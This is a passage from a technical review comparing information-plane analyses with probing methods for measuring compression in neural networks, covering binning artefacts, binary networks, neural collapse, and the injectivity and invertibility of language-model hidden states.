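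Lippl and colleagues propose a different test, probabilistic transfer, which examines how a system uses uncertainty, whatever else it stores. Suppose that a system learns to report Y² on trials with almost no uncertainty. On a later trial, its posterior for Y has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected value of Y² is then 10² + 2² = 104, whereas squaring the best estimate gives 100. This expected value is a weighted sum of the probabilities of each value of Y. If a layer holds those probabilities, a linear readout that has learned the right weights on near-certain trials will give 104 without further training. A readout of copied spike counts may not, because training on near-certain trials does not determine its response to low counts.

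## How the probe measures compare with the information plane

The main alternative to probing is the information plane, which plots a layer's estimated I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and its estimated I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. During training, a layer moves up when it gains information about the task variable and left when it loses information about the input. A researcher could draw a similar plot from the scores of an input probe and a task probe. The two plots can differ because binned estimates of mutual information and probe scores respond to different changes in the activations.

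### The original experiment

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed the information plane in 2015. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) used it to follow small networks through training. Each input had 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, giving 4,096 equally likely inputs. The label depended on a property that stays the same when the sphere rotates. The inputs therefore fall into 64 groups, and inputs in the same group have the same label probabilities, so a minimal sufficient representation needs at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information. The label was slightly random, and I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits.

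The main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh units. To get a finite estimate, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin. The state of a layer is then the list of its units' bins, so a 3-unit layer has 30³ = 27,000 possible states. Since the input determines the state, I(X; binned T) equals the entropy of the states, which they calculated by counting how many of the 4,096 inputs landed in each one. The estimate falls when inputs that had different states come to share one.

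Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different starting weights, and all 50 followed similar paths. In the first few hundred epochs, information about the label rose. For the rest of training, which lasted about 10,000 epochs, information about the input fell. They called these the fitting and compression phases.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby explained the second phase of training by the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Early in training, different batches pushed the weights in much the same direction. After about 350 epochs, the average push was small compared with the variation between batches, and the weights moved almost at random among settings that fitted the training data. They argued that this random movement erases input details that the task does not need, and that it is largely why deep networks do not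 overfit.

When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, however, the compression phase also removed a good deal of information about the label, which complicates this argument.

### Saturation and compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code and found the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU. A ReLU has no upper limit, so they used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations reached during training. Estimated I(X;T) now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator that places a small Gaussian cloud around each activation instead of binning. In the ReLU network, only the last layer, which used a sigmoid, compressed.

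A model with a single unit shows why. Its input X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output T = tanh(wX) is sorted into 30 bins.

- When w is small, every activation is close to zero and falls into a few central bins, so the estimate is low.
- As w grows, the activations spread over more bins and the estimate rises.
- When w is very large, tanh saturates. Nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, only the two outermost bins are in regular use, and the estimate falls towards 1 bit.

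A tanh network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones will seem to fit and then compress. With a ReLU, half of the inputs give zero and the other half spread over more and more bins of fixed width as the weights grow, so the mutual information estimate keeps rising.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression comes from randomness in training. They trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the variation between batches, and found about as much compression as with batches. The shift from consistent to noisy gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress. That shift seems to be real even if it does not cause compression. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes it in networks that learn to solve differential equations, followed by a third stage in which the gradients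 become consistent again.

Another of their experiments resembles probing for an unneeded variable. Only some of the inputs mattered for the task. During training, information about the irrelevant inputs fell while information about the input as a whole rose. The fall happened while the network was fitting the data, with no separate phase afterwards. A plot of total I(X;T) would not have shown this fall.

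Later work showed that networks can compress even when their activation function does not saturate at both ends. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the activations and averaged over 50 starting points for each activation function. Tanh networks compressed most, but networks with ELU, Swish or a centred softplus, none of which saturates at both ends, also compressed. Individual ReLU networks sometimes compressed, though their average showed no distinct phases. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a study in which ReLU networks trained on MNIST compressed only when training included weight decay.

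### Compression as clustering

In these experiments, the binning was part of the measurement and had no effect on the network. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, so later layers received the noisy values.

They illustrate the result with a single tanh unit and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output. As the weight grows, the outputs separate. Then the outputs for −3 and −1 both approach −1 and become indistinguishable under the noise, and the output for 1 later joins them. If the inputs are equally likely, the unit's information about the input rises from zero to nearly 2 bits, drops to 1.5 and ends at 0.81, which equals H(Y). The unit therefore finishes as a minimal sufficient representation.

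In a noisy version of the 12-bit experiment, I(X;T) also fell when activations for inputs of the same class clustered together and rose when they spread out. The entropy of the binned activations changed similarly, although its values differed. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that earlier studies of deterministic networks had been tracking clustering, because the true mutual information in those networks could not have changed.

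In an experiment that intervened on the clustering, a penalty that kept each weight matrix close to orthonormal stopped most tanh units from saturating, and compression almost disappeared. Accuracy on new inputs was 98%, against 97% for the network that compressed. In the compressing network, the loss on new inputs began to rise at around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. The result shows that a network can generalise well without compression, but a one-point difference on a single small task is weak evidence about which network is better in general.

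Binning also failed to detect clustering in a larger network. Goldfeld and colleagues used just two bins per unit on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, but the estimate stayed near its maximum of log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training, because almost every one of the 10,000 images had its own combination of bins. Measurements of single units and of the distances between activations, however, showed that the activations for images of the same digit were moving closer together.

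### When the input determines the label

The vertical axis, I(T;Y), also has problems. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that trained layers lie close to the information bottleneck bound, the highest I(T;Y) that any representation can reach for a given I(X;T), and that different layers are at different trade-offs between the two. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) examines the bound's shape when each input has only one correct label.

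When the label is a deterministic function of the input, every bit T contains about X can also be a bit about Y, until T has all H(Y) bits. The bound therefore rises at 45 degrees until both axes equal H(Y), then stays flat. If the network's output is nearly always right, the data-processing inequality puts every layer near the top of the plane. The layers can then differ in how much they compress the input, but hardly in how much information they contain about the label. The original 12-bit task had slightly random labels, but Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that the conclusion holds approximately for nearly deterministic labels.

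Being on the bound is also only weak evidence that a representation is useful. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and T gives the correct class for a random half of the inputs and a blank for the rest. T has 1.66 bits of information about X and 1.66 bits about Y, which puts it exactly on the bound, although it encodes nothing about X except the label.

Task probes can still separate the layers of an accurate network, because usable information can rise with depth even when mutual information does not.

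### A review of conflicting results

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) compared 20 studies. Five found no compression and nine found inconsistent results. Six argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation.

Geiger traces much of the conflict to the estimators. The true I(X;T) is infinite or constant in most of these networks, so studies that use different estimators plot different quantities, even if they label the axes the same way. Most of these quantities depend on the geometry of the activations, and they fall when the activations form tight clusters or when the whole set shrinks.

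The estimates are also inconsistent with rules that true mutual information must follow. In a network with layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units, the estimate for the fourth layer stayed above the estimate for the third throughout training. The fourth layer receives all its information from the third, so it cannot contain more. But it has 12 units and the third has only two, so the inputs can be spread over many more states in the fourth layer.

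Another study estimated that the last layer of an MNIST classifier had about 1 bit of information about the digit, while reporting 96.93% accuracy. Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate a guess can be for a given amount of information, shows that this is impossible. With ten equally common classes, such accuracy requires at least

3.32 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 3.0 bits.

Here 0.20 is the entropy of whether the guess is right, and 0.10 is the error rate times log₂ 9. A task probe is much less likely to give such a result, because the classifier's own output layer is one of the decoders the probe could learn.

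Geiger concludes that minimality, as measured by I(X;T), is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation in deterministic networks. Geiger still defends the information plane as a way to observe geometry, because it summarises an entire layer's clustering and class separation in two numbers.

### Networks in which mutual information is finite

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, removed the degeneracy by changing the network so that each unit in the layers they measured outputs 0 or 1. A layer of D units then has at most 2ᴰ states, I(X;T) is at most D bits, and there is no bin width to choose. As before, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the states. They estimated it from how often each state occurred on a validation set, which is called the plug-in estimate.

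A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for training. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore replaced its slope with 1 when a unit's input was between −1 and 1, and with 0 otherwise. The weights kept their full precision.

#### How many units the estimate can handle

Mutual information can be impossible to estimate even when it is finite. With N samples, the plug-in estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which it reaches when every sample produces a different layer state. For 10,000 images, the limit is 13.3 bits, but a layer of 20 binary units can hold up to 20 bits.

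Nothnagel and Geiger use a theoretical result on entropy estimation to decide when the estimate is reliable. If there are k possible states, the number of samples should grow at least as fast as k²/(log₂ k)². Ignoring constant factors, this gives the following requirements:

| Binary units | Possible states | Samples needed | Largest possible I(X;T) | Largest estimate from 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
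| 7 | 128 | about 330 | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10,000 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 2.7 billion | 20 bits | 13.3 bits |

Beyond the reliable range, the estimate hardly responds to changes in the true information. If a 20-unit layer goes from using all its states equally often to using only 2¹⁴ of them, the true information falls from 20 bits to 14, but the average estimate from 10,000 samples falls only from 13.3 bits to about 12.7. In a test on random bit strings, Nothnagel and Geiger found that estimates from 1,000 samples became too low at around seven or eight bits and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

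They apply the same reasoning to earlier studies. One measured layers of 20 binary units with 60,000 samples. Another used 8-bit activations, for which even a layer of eight units would require about 10³⁵ samples.

Too few samples distort the vertical axis in the other direction. If every sample has a different state, the state identifies the label, and estimated I(T;Y) equals the entropy of the labels in the sample even if T is unrelated to Y. Narrow layers can have this problem too. If ten binary units use all 1,024 states equally often and contain no information about ten equally common classes, the estimate from 10,000 samples would average almost 0.8 bits instead of zero. Such coincidences would not improve a probe's score on new examples.

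#### Compression in 375 networks

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, for 3,000 epochs. They used the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture and the strength of weight decay, and measured only narrow layers, nearly all within the reliable range.

Their compression factor is the percentage drop from the highest estimate of I(X;T) to the average over the last 50 epochs. Compression occurred on all four datasets, and the factor was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments. In one MNIST network, the estimate for the last hidden layer ended only slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The layer had almost reduced each digit class to a single pattern of ones and zeros, which is close to a minimal sufficient representation by the exact definition.

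The timing often differed from the original account. In the networks that Nothnagel and Geiger examined in detail, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that small random weights already produce varied patterns of ones and zeros in these networks, whereas in a real-valued network such weights produce small activations that fall into a few shared bins. If so, the early rise in I(X;T) in binned studies may come mostly from the binning. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, compression came early and ran ahead of the gain in information about the label.

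The compression factor is positive whenever a layer's I(X;T) ends training below its peak, even if it is rising at that point. This happened in a FashionMNIST network, where the last hidden layer's I(X;T) rose late in training towards that of the layer before it. If the two became equal, the last layer would be a one-to-one recoding of the previous one and would add no compression.

#### Compression and accuracy

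Nothnagel and Geiger then calculated the rank correlation between a layer's final I(X;T) and the network's accuracy on the validation set. A negative correlation means that the more compressed networks were more accurate. These are some of the results for the last hidden layer:

| Dataset | Network | Correlation of I(X;T) with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, 1,024–20–20–20–10 | −0.761 |
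| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.642 |
| MNIST | LeNet5 | −0.573 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with narrower layers | −0.262 (not significant) |
| 12-bit task | Fully connected, 10–8–6–4 | +0.546 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected, 50–10–10 | +0.768 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected with a bottleneck | +0.857 |

Of the 19 reported correlations, 12 were significantly positive, four were significantly negative, and three were not statistically significant. Compression was therefore associated with lower accuracy more often than with higher accuracy in these networks.

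Some of the positive correlations arise because some of the bottleneck networks have a layer with only two binary units. Such a layer has four states, so the network can predict at most four of the ten classes, and both its accuracy and its I(X;T) must be low. Strong weight decay can have a similar effect by preventing the network from learning the task. As Nothnagel and Geiger note, a representation can be compressed because it has lost either irrelevant information or information about the label.

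The quantities already on the plane can separate the two cases. Their difference, I(X;T) − I(T;Y), equals I(X;T|Y), the information about the input that remains in T once the label is known. Nothnagel and Geiger correlated accuracy with I(X;T) alone, so their results do not show whether networks with lower I(X;T|Y) generalise better.

### Within-class spread and weight decay

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) studies this excess directly. In neural collapse, which often appears late in training, the activations of all training examples in a class converge towards a single point. The closer together these activations are, the less information they contain about which member of the class the network received.

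To make the information finite, Sakamoto and Sato add a little Gaussian noise to the last hidden layer in their analysis. They first divide the activations by the length of the longest activation vector, so that shrinking the entire layer makes no difference. If V is the average squared distance of the rescaled activations from their class mean, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the same scale, they prove that

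I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²) nats.

With V = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the excess is at most 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. With σ = 0.01, the bound for the same network is 72 bits. The bound therefore gives little information until the spread within classes is about as small as the noise level, which the researcher chooses.

Sakamoto and Sato also explain why compression can come late. For networks trained with squared loss and weight decay, they prove that the time needed to fit the training data scales with 1/η, while the time needed for the classes to collapse scales with 1/(λη), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. With λ = 0.01, collapse can take about a hundred times as long as fitting, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof requires a smooth activation function, layers that narrow in a certain way and particular starting weights.

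The test of this idea used a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, with starting weights eight times larger than usual. These settings produce grokking, in which accuracy on new examples improves long after the network has fitted its training data. As predicted, the within-class spread fell at about the same time as test accuracy improved, and both happened earlier with stronger weight decay. Estimates of the excess information also fell earlier with stronger weight decay. These estimates required compressing the variables to four dimensions, and some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. A second measure of statistical dependence showed the same trend.

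This account fits the finding that weight decay can make ReLU networks compress. It fits the binary networks less well, since stronger weight decay sometimes raised their I(X;T). Sakamoto and Sato prove that collapse limits the excess information, but a layer can also lose information in other ways.

### A fall in binned information with no loss to an input probe

Two one-unit examples show how the information plane and the probes can disagree. In the first, X is uniform between −1 and 1, and the layer only rescales it, so T = wX. During training, w shrinks from 1 to 1/15, as it might under weight decay. The information plane uses 30 fixed bins between −1 and 1, each 1/15 wide.

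At w = 1, the activations fill all 30 bins equally, which gives log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits. At w = 1/15, they fill only the two bins on either side of zero, which gives 1 bit. On the information plane, this change appears as a loss of almost four bits of information about the input.

When T is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 before it is given to the input probe, the probe's result is the same at every stage. The rescaling turns T into √3·X whatever the value of w, so a linear probe reconstructs X perfectly. The next layer of the network could do the same rescaling by using larger weights.

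The rescaling matters in practice. Suppose the probe predicts X as aT, starts at a = 0, and takes 100 steps of gradient descent on the squared error with a learning rate of 0.5. The remaining error is then (1 − w²/3)¹⁰⁰X, and R² is 1 − (1 − w²/3)²⁰⁰.

| w | Bins in use | Binned I(X;T) | R² with rescaled inputs | R² after 100 steps without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.91 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
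| 1/5 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 1/15 | 2 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Without rescaling, the result of a probe that stops training too early depends on the scale of the activations, as the binned estimates do. A researcher who tracks an input probe over training should therefore standardise the activations again at each checkpoint, or use the exact linear solution, which does not depend on scale.

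The second example is the saturating unit T = tanh(wX) with normally distributed X. As w grows without limit, T approaches the sign of X, and both methods show a loss. The binned estimate falls to 1 bit, and the R² of a linear input probe falls from nearly 1 to 2/π ≈ 0.64. In exact arithmetic, a nonlinear probe could still undo tanh and recover X. But in single precision, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for any number above about 9, so at w = 100 the unit outputs 1 for every X above about 0.09, and no probe can tell those inputs apart.

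Clustering is an intermediate case. Suppose each class has its own point, and T is this point plus 0.001 times the remaining detail of the input. Bins of ordinary width capture only the class. If the detail is linear in the input, an exact linear probe can recover it by multiplying it by 1,000, but a regularised probe or one trained briefly will not recover most of it. This supports Sakamoto and Sato's description of reconstruction loss as an indirect proxy for compression.

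### Side by side

The table compares the binned information plane for real-valued networks with a pair of probes.

| | Binned information plane | Task probe and input probe |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Mutual information of X and Y with the binned activations | Information about X and Y that a chosen class of decoders can extract from T |
| Direction of error | Below the true I(X;T), which is often infinite; too few samples push I(T;Y) up | Too low for both X and Y, apart from chance variation in the test set |
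| Invertible re-encoding of T | Can change both estimates, even if it only rescales T | No effect if the probe class can absorb it, as linear probes absorb invertible matrices; otherwise the score can rise or fall |
| Main choice by the researcher | Width and placement of the bins | Probe class, loss and training procedure |
| Data needed | Can grow exponentially with the number of units | Grows with the complexity of the probe |
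| Cost per checkpoint | One pass over the data, then counting | One pass over the data, then training at least two probes per layer |
| Meaning of a fall on the input axis | More inputs share a state, because activations have clustered, saturated or shrunk | These decoders reconstruct the input less accurately |

For small layers, binning takes much less computation than training probes. Training two probes for each of five layers at 100 checkpoints takes 1,000 runs, before any repeats from different random starts. For wide layers, this saving doesn't help if every input has its own binned state. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* cites an estimator designed for convolutional networks that did not scale to the widths of VGG or ResNet. The paper's own probes could handle both families.

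Noisy and binary networks are exceptions to the first column. Their I(X;T) is a real property of the network, and an invertible re-encoding of a binary layer doesn't change it. But researchers can estimate it well only for narrow layers, and adding noise or making activations binary may change what the network learns.

### Which questions each method can answer

The binned plane is suited to questions about geometry. It can show when units saturate, when the members of a class cluster, and how weight decay or a new activation function changes either process. Repeating the analysis with bins scaled to each layer's current range helps separate clustering from shrinking, because shrinking alone does not change the rescaled estimate. In narrow binary layers, the plane can also show whether information has been erased and whether one layer only recodes another.

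Probes are useful for studying what later layers could use. They can measure separately how well the label, the input and a specified property can be predicted from a layer, even when the layer has hundreds of units. Neither probes nor the information plane can show that a deterministic real-valued layer has lost mutual information with its input.

Results from both methods show that training can remove information about a particular property that the task does not need. Saxe and colleagues found this for task-irrelevant inputs, and Kleinman and colleagues found it when they probed for the colour of a checkerboard and for fine class labels. Neither method shows a consistent pattern over the course of training. Fine-label information fell only under some training settings, and binned studies have found early compression, late compression and no compression.

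Researchers using each method have also found layers that seem to keep most of their input. Information-plane estimates come close to their limit of log₂ N in wide and convolutional layers, and input probes reconstruct the input well from some networks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because an estimate at its limit would hardly change if the layer lost several bits.

The evidence on generalisation is less consistent. The arbitrary-label probes of Dubois and colleagues tracked the generalisation gap moderately well, whereas the correlation between I(X;T) and generalisation had no consistent sign in binary networks. One likely reason is that I(X;T) also falls when a network loses information about the class. This loss does not improve the minimality score from the probes, which use arbitrary labels within each class. Some of the binary networks underfitted in this way, but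 Dubois and colleagues had excluded such networks from their sample.

Narrow binary layers would allow a direct test of how much probes miss. A layer of ten binary units has at most 1,024 states, so with enough data the best possible input probe is a lookup table that gives the average input for each state. A researcher could calculate I(X;T) along with the scores of this table and an ordinary probe at the same checkpoints. The gap between the two scores would measure the ordinary probe's shortfall, and changes in the gap during training would show whether an apparent compression phase came from the layer or from the probe.

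## Applying the measures to language models

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most current models are decoder-only transformers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position, using only the tokens up to that position. The last layer's state at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. This structure allows more choices of the target Y and the representation T than an image classifier does, and the same model can look minimal under one choice but not under another.

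### Choosing Y, T and N for text

The obvious task variable Y is the next token, because language models are trained to predict it with log loss. But as with other natural data, nobody knows the posterior, the true distribution of the next token after a given text. The posterior is easier to estimate when Y concerns the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will solve a maths problem, because the researcher can run the model many times from the same partial solution and count the successes.

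T is harder to choose because later positions can use the states of earlier ones through attention, so no single state has to hold everything needed for the rest of the text.

Suppose a story introduces a guest who is equally likely to be called Anna or Maria, and does not mention the name again for 200 tokens. Fifty tokens after the introduction, the name does not affect the next token, but it provides 1 bit of information about the rest of the text.

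| T | What the model has to predict | Does T have to contain the name? |
|---|---|---|
| State at the latest position | The next token | No |
| State at the latest position | The rest of the text, with access to earlier states | No, because later positions can get it from earlier states |
| State at the latest position | The rest of the text, without access to earlier states | Yes |
| States at all positions | The rest of the text | Yes, in at least one state |

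If a probe finds the name in the latest state, that state is not minimal for predicting the next token, but this is not a flaw if the model has to continue the story from that state alone. Researchers testing for an unneeded variable N therefore have to specify how much of the following text Y includes. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, points out that any earlier token may matter later, and that usually nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

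### Different prompts give different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer almost surely maps different prompts to different last-token states. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and components that are real-analytic in the weights (equal to their Taylor series near every point). The GELU activation function meets the last condition, but ReLU does not. The initial weights must be drawn at random from a distribution with a density, and training must consist of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

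The proof runs as follows:

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
3. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can focus on the first mismatch.
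4. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them at once.
5. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero throughout training.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last-token state at every layer. Like other one-to-one representations, these states are exactly sufficient for any Y, even in an untrained model, but not minimal if any two prompts give Y the same distribution.

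The same problem arises when Y is a token drawn from the model's own next-token distribution. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to these distributions, showing that they also almost surely differ between any two prompts. A minimal representation must therefore distinguish every prompt, which makes every layer exactly minimal, along with the unprocessed prompt. The exact definition cannot distinguish a trained layer from an untrained one under either choice of Y.

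Real models use finite-precision numbers, which the theorem does not cover. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. However, nearly all of these prompts are meaningless strings, and ordinary texts that share a state could still be extremely rare.

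Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any of the models they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produced none either. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. As prompts became longer, the hardest ones to separate also moved closer together relative to the number of tokens they differed by.

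### Recovering the text

Researchers had reconstructed text from a model's internal numbers before anyone proved that only one text could match them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which starts from an embedding, a single vector that summarises a passage for use in search. One trained network guesses the text, and the method embeds that guess. A second trained network then revises the guess using its text, both embeddings and the difference between them, and the cycle repeats (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025). In its best setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026).

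Vec2Text is a more powerful input probe than the ones in earlier sections because it can run the frozen encoder on its own guesses, whereas an ordinary probe must learn the inverse mapping from examples alone.

Nikolaou and colleagues need no trained decoder. Their algorithm, SIPIT, requires the states at every position of one layer:

1. At the first position, try tokens from the vocabulary until the model produces the observed state. That token is the first one in the prompt.
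2. Keep it, and try tokens at the second position in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

SIPIT tries each token in the vocabulary at most once per position, using gradients to choose which to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. SIPIT also recovered all its test prompts from Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

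Having the state at every position makes this search feasible. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so SIPIT needs at most about a million trials for a 20-token prompt. With only the last state, a search over whole prompts would have about 10⁹⁴ candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that recovery has one correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

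### What an input probe finds in the last state

Badger measured how much of a prompt a decoder with a limited budget can recover from the last state alone. The procedure froze a model, took the last layer's state at the last position, and trained a decoder, usually as large as the model, to reproduce all the tokens. The limit for a feasible decoder was about 24 hours of training on an H100, a high-end AI processor. These are the shares of tokens that the decoders got right on web text:

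| Frozen model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| BERT large, mathematical text | 72.3% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 9.6% |

The injectivity theorem implies that the last state of a decoder-only model such as Llama almost surely determines all 512 tokens, yet this decoder recovers about one in twenty. The two results are compatible because the theorem does not limit the computation needed to recover the tokens. Usable information depends on the decoder, so it can differ between models whose last states have the same mutual information with the prompt.

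Badger also trained small transformers as reference networks. At 512 tokens, the decoder recovered 5.0% of the prompt from a model trained to predict the next token, 4.7% from an untrained one, and 33.5% from an autoencoder, a model trained to reproduce its input. Next-token training left the prompt about as hard to recover as random weights did, so the low score is not evidence that training compressed the input. The score may not even depend on the state, since a decoder that ignored the state and always guessed a common token would also get a few per cent right.

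The autoencoder gives a partial check on the decoder. When Badger trained the encoder and decoder together, they reproduced 43.3% of the tokens, so the state held at least that much. A new decoder trained on the frozen encoder recovered 33.5%. That loss is substantial but far too small to explain the gap between 33.5% and 5%. However, an autoencoder learns a code that suits this kind of decoder, while a next-token model may store the prompt in a form that is much harder to decode.

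Badger also reports an entropy ratio as the share of the input's information that the state contains. The ratio compares the decoder's loss with the loss of guessing uniformly among all tokens. A decoder can beat a uniform guess by learning which tokens are common, so it can score above zero without using the state. The untrained transformer, for example, has a ratio of 0.26. Replacing the uniform loss with the best loss achievable without T would make the numerator a measure of usable information.

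Another experiment suggests that the training objective limits what information is available from a state. Badger built models in which an encoder compresses each block of 256 tokens into one vector for a decoder to use. A model trained only to predict the next token copied earlier text with 43.7% accuracy, about the same as its 43.2% accuracy on next-token prediction. Training on both copying and next-token prediction raised copying accuracy to 86.1% and lowered next-token accuracy only to 42.1%.

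### Other measures of compression

Several recent studies report compression in language models without using probes. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, brought the information plane to models with billions of parameters by replacing hard bins with soft ones:

1. Rescale every hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose random points on the unit sphere, and assign each state to all of them in proportions that depend on how close their directions are.
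3. Average these proportions over all states and compute the entropy.
4. Repeat for the states that share a label, such as the current token, and subtract the average of these entropies from the first one.

The result estimates how much the soft bins reveal about the label. Conklin and colleagues cannot use the whole prompt as the label because most prompts occur only once. They use the current token or the last two to four tokens as the label for X, and the tokens that follow as the label for Y. Their estimate of I(X;T) is therefore closer to information about a named variable, the recent text, than about the whole input.

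In OLMo2 7B, whose training checkpoints are public, information about the following tokens rose first, and then information about the current token fell for most of training. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but in the 1-billion-parameter version, information about the current token did not fall meaningfully. Across 47 models, the ratio of following-token to current-token information had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks.

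Information about the current token can fall without the state holding less about the prompt, because the state may instead vary more with the surrounding text. Conklin and colleagues found that better models had proportionally less information about single tokens and more about their context.

They also describe the models as approaching the information bottleneck bound, drawn as the line where the two kinds of information are equal. The data-processing inequality guarantees this bound only if T depends only on X. If X is just the current token, T can also contain information from earlier tokens that helps to predict Y, so a model could in principle cross the line. Being close to the line is therefore weaker evidence of optimal compression than it seems.

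Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly the states in a prompt spread over directions and involves neither X nor Y. It equals Σ pⱼ log₂ (1/pⱼ), where pⱼ is the share of the states' total squared length along the jth principal direction. In Pythia, a decoder-only model, the entropy dipped in the middle layers, and the dip deepened during training. BERT, which processes text in both directions, showed little change. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found that matrix entropy also fell and rose again with depth in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

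Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as the model filtering out details. They tested the layers of several models on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering, and nearly always found a middle layer that did better than the last. These scores resemble task-probe results more closely than entropy does, and they show that the compressed layers still hold plenty of usable information.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the dip to a single token. In the middle layers, the state of the token that marks the beginning of the text can become thousands of times longer than usual, which lowers the entropy. For example, if 100 states of length 1 point in perpendicular directions, each has a share of 1/100, and the entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If the first state grows to length 100, its share becomes 10,000/10,099 =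 0.99, and the entropy falls to 0.14 bits. The other 99 states have not changed, so a probe could decode them exactly as before.

To test this explanation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what one component of Llama 3 8B's first layer adds to that token's state. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The dip is therefore poor evidence that the middle layers erase information about the input.

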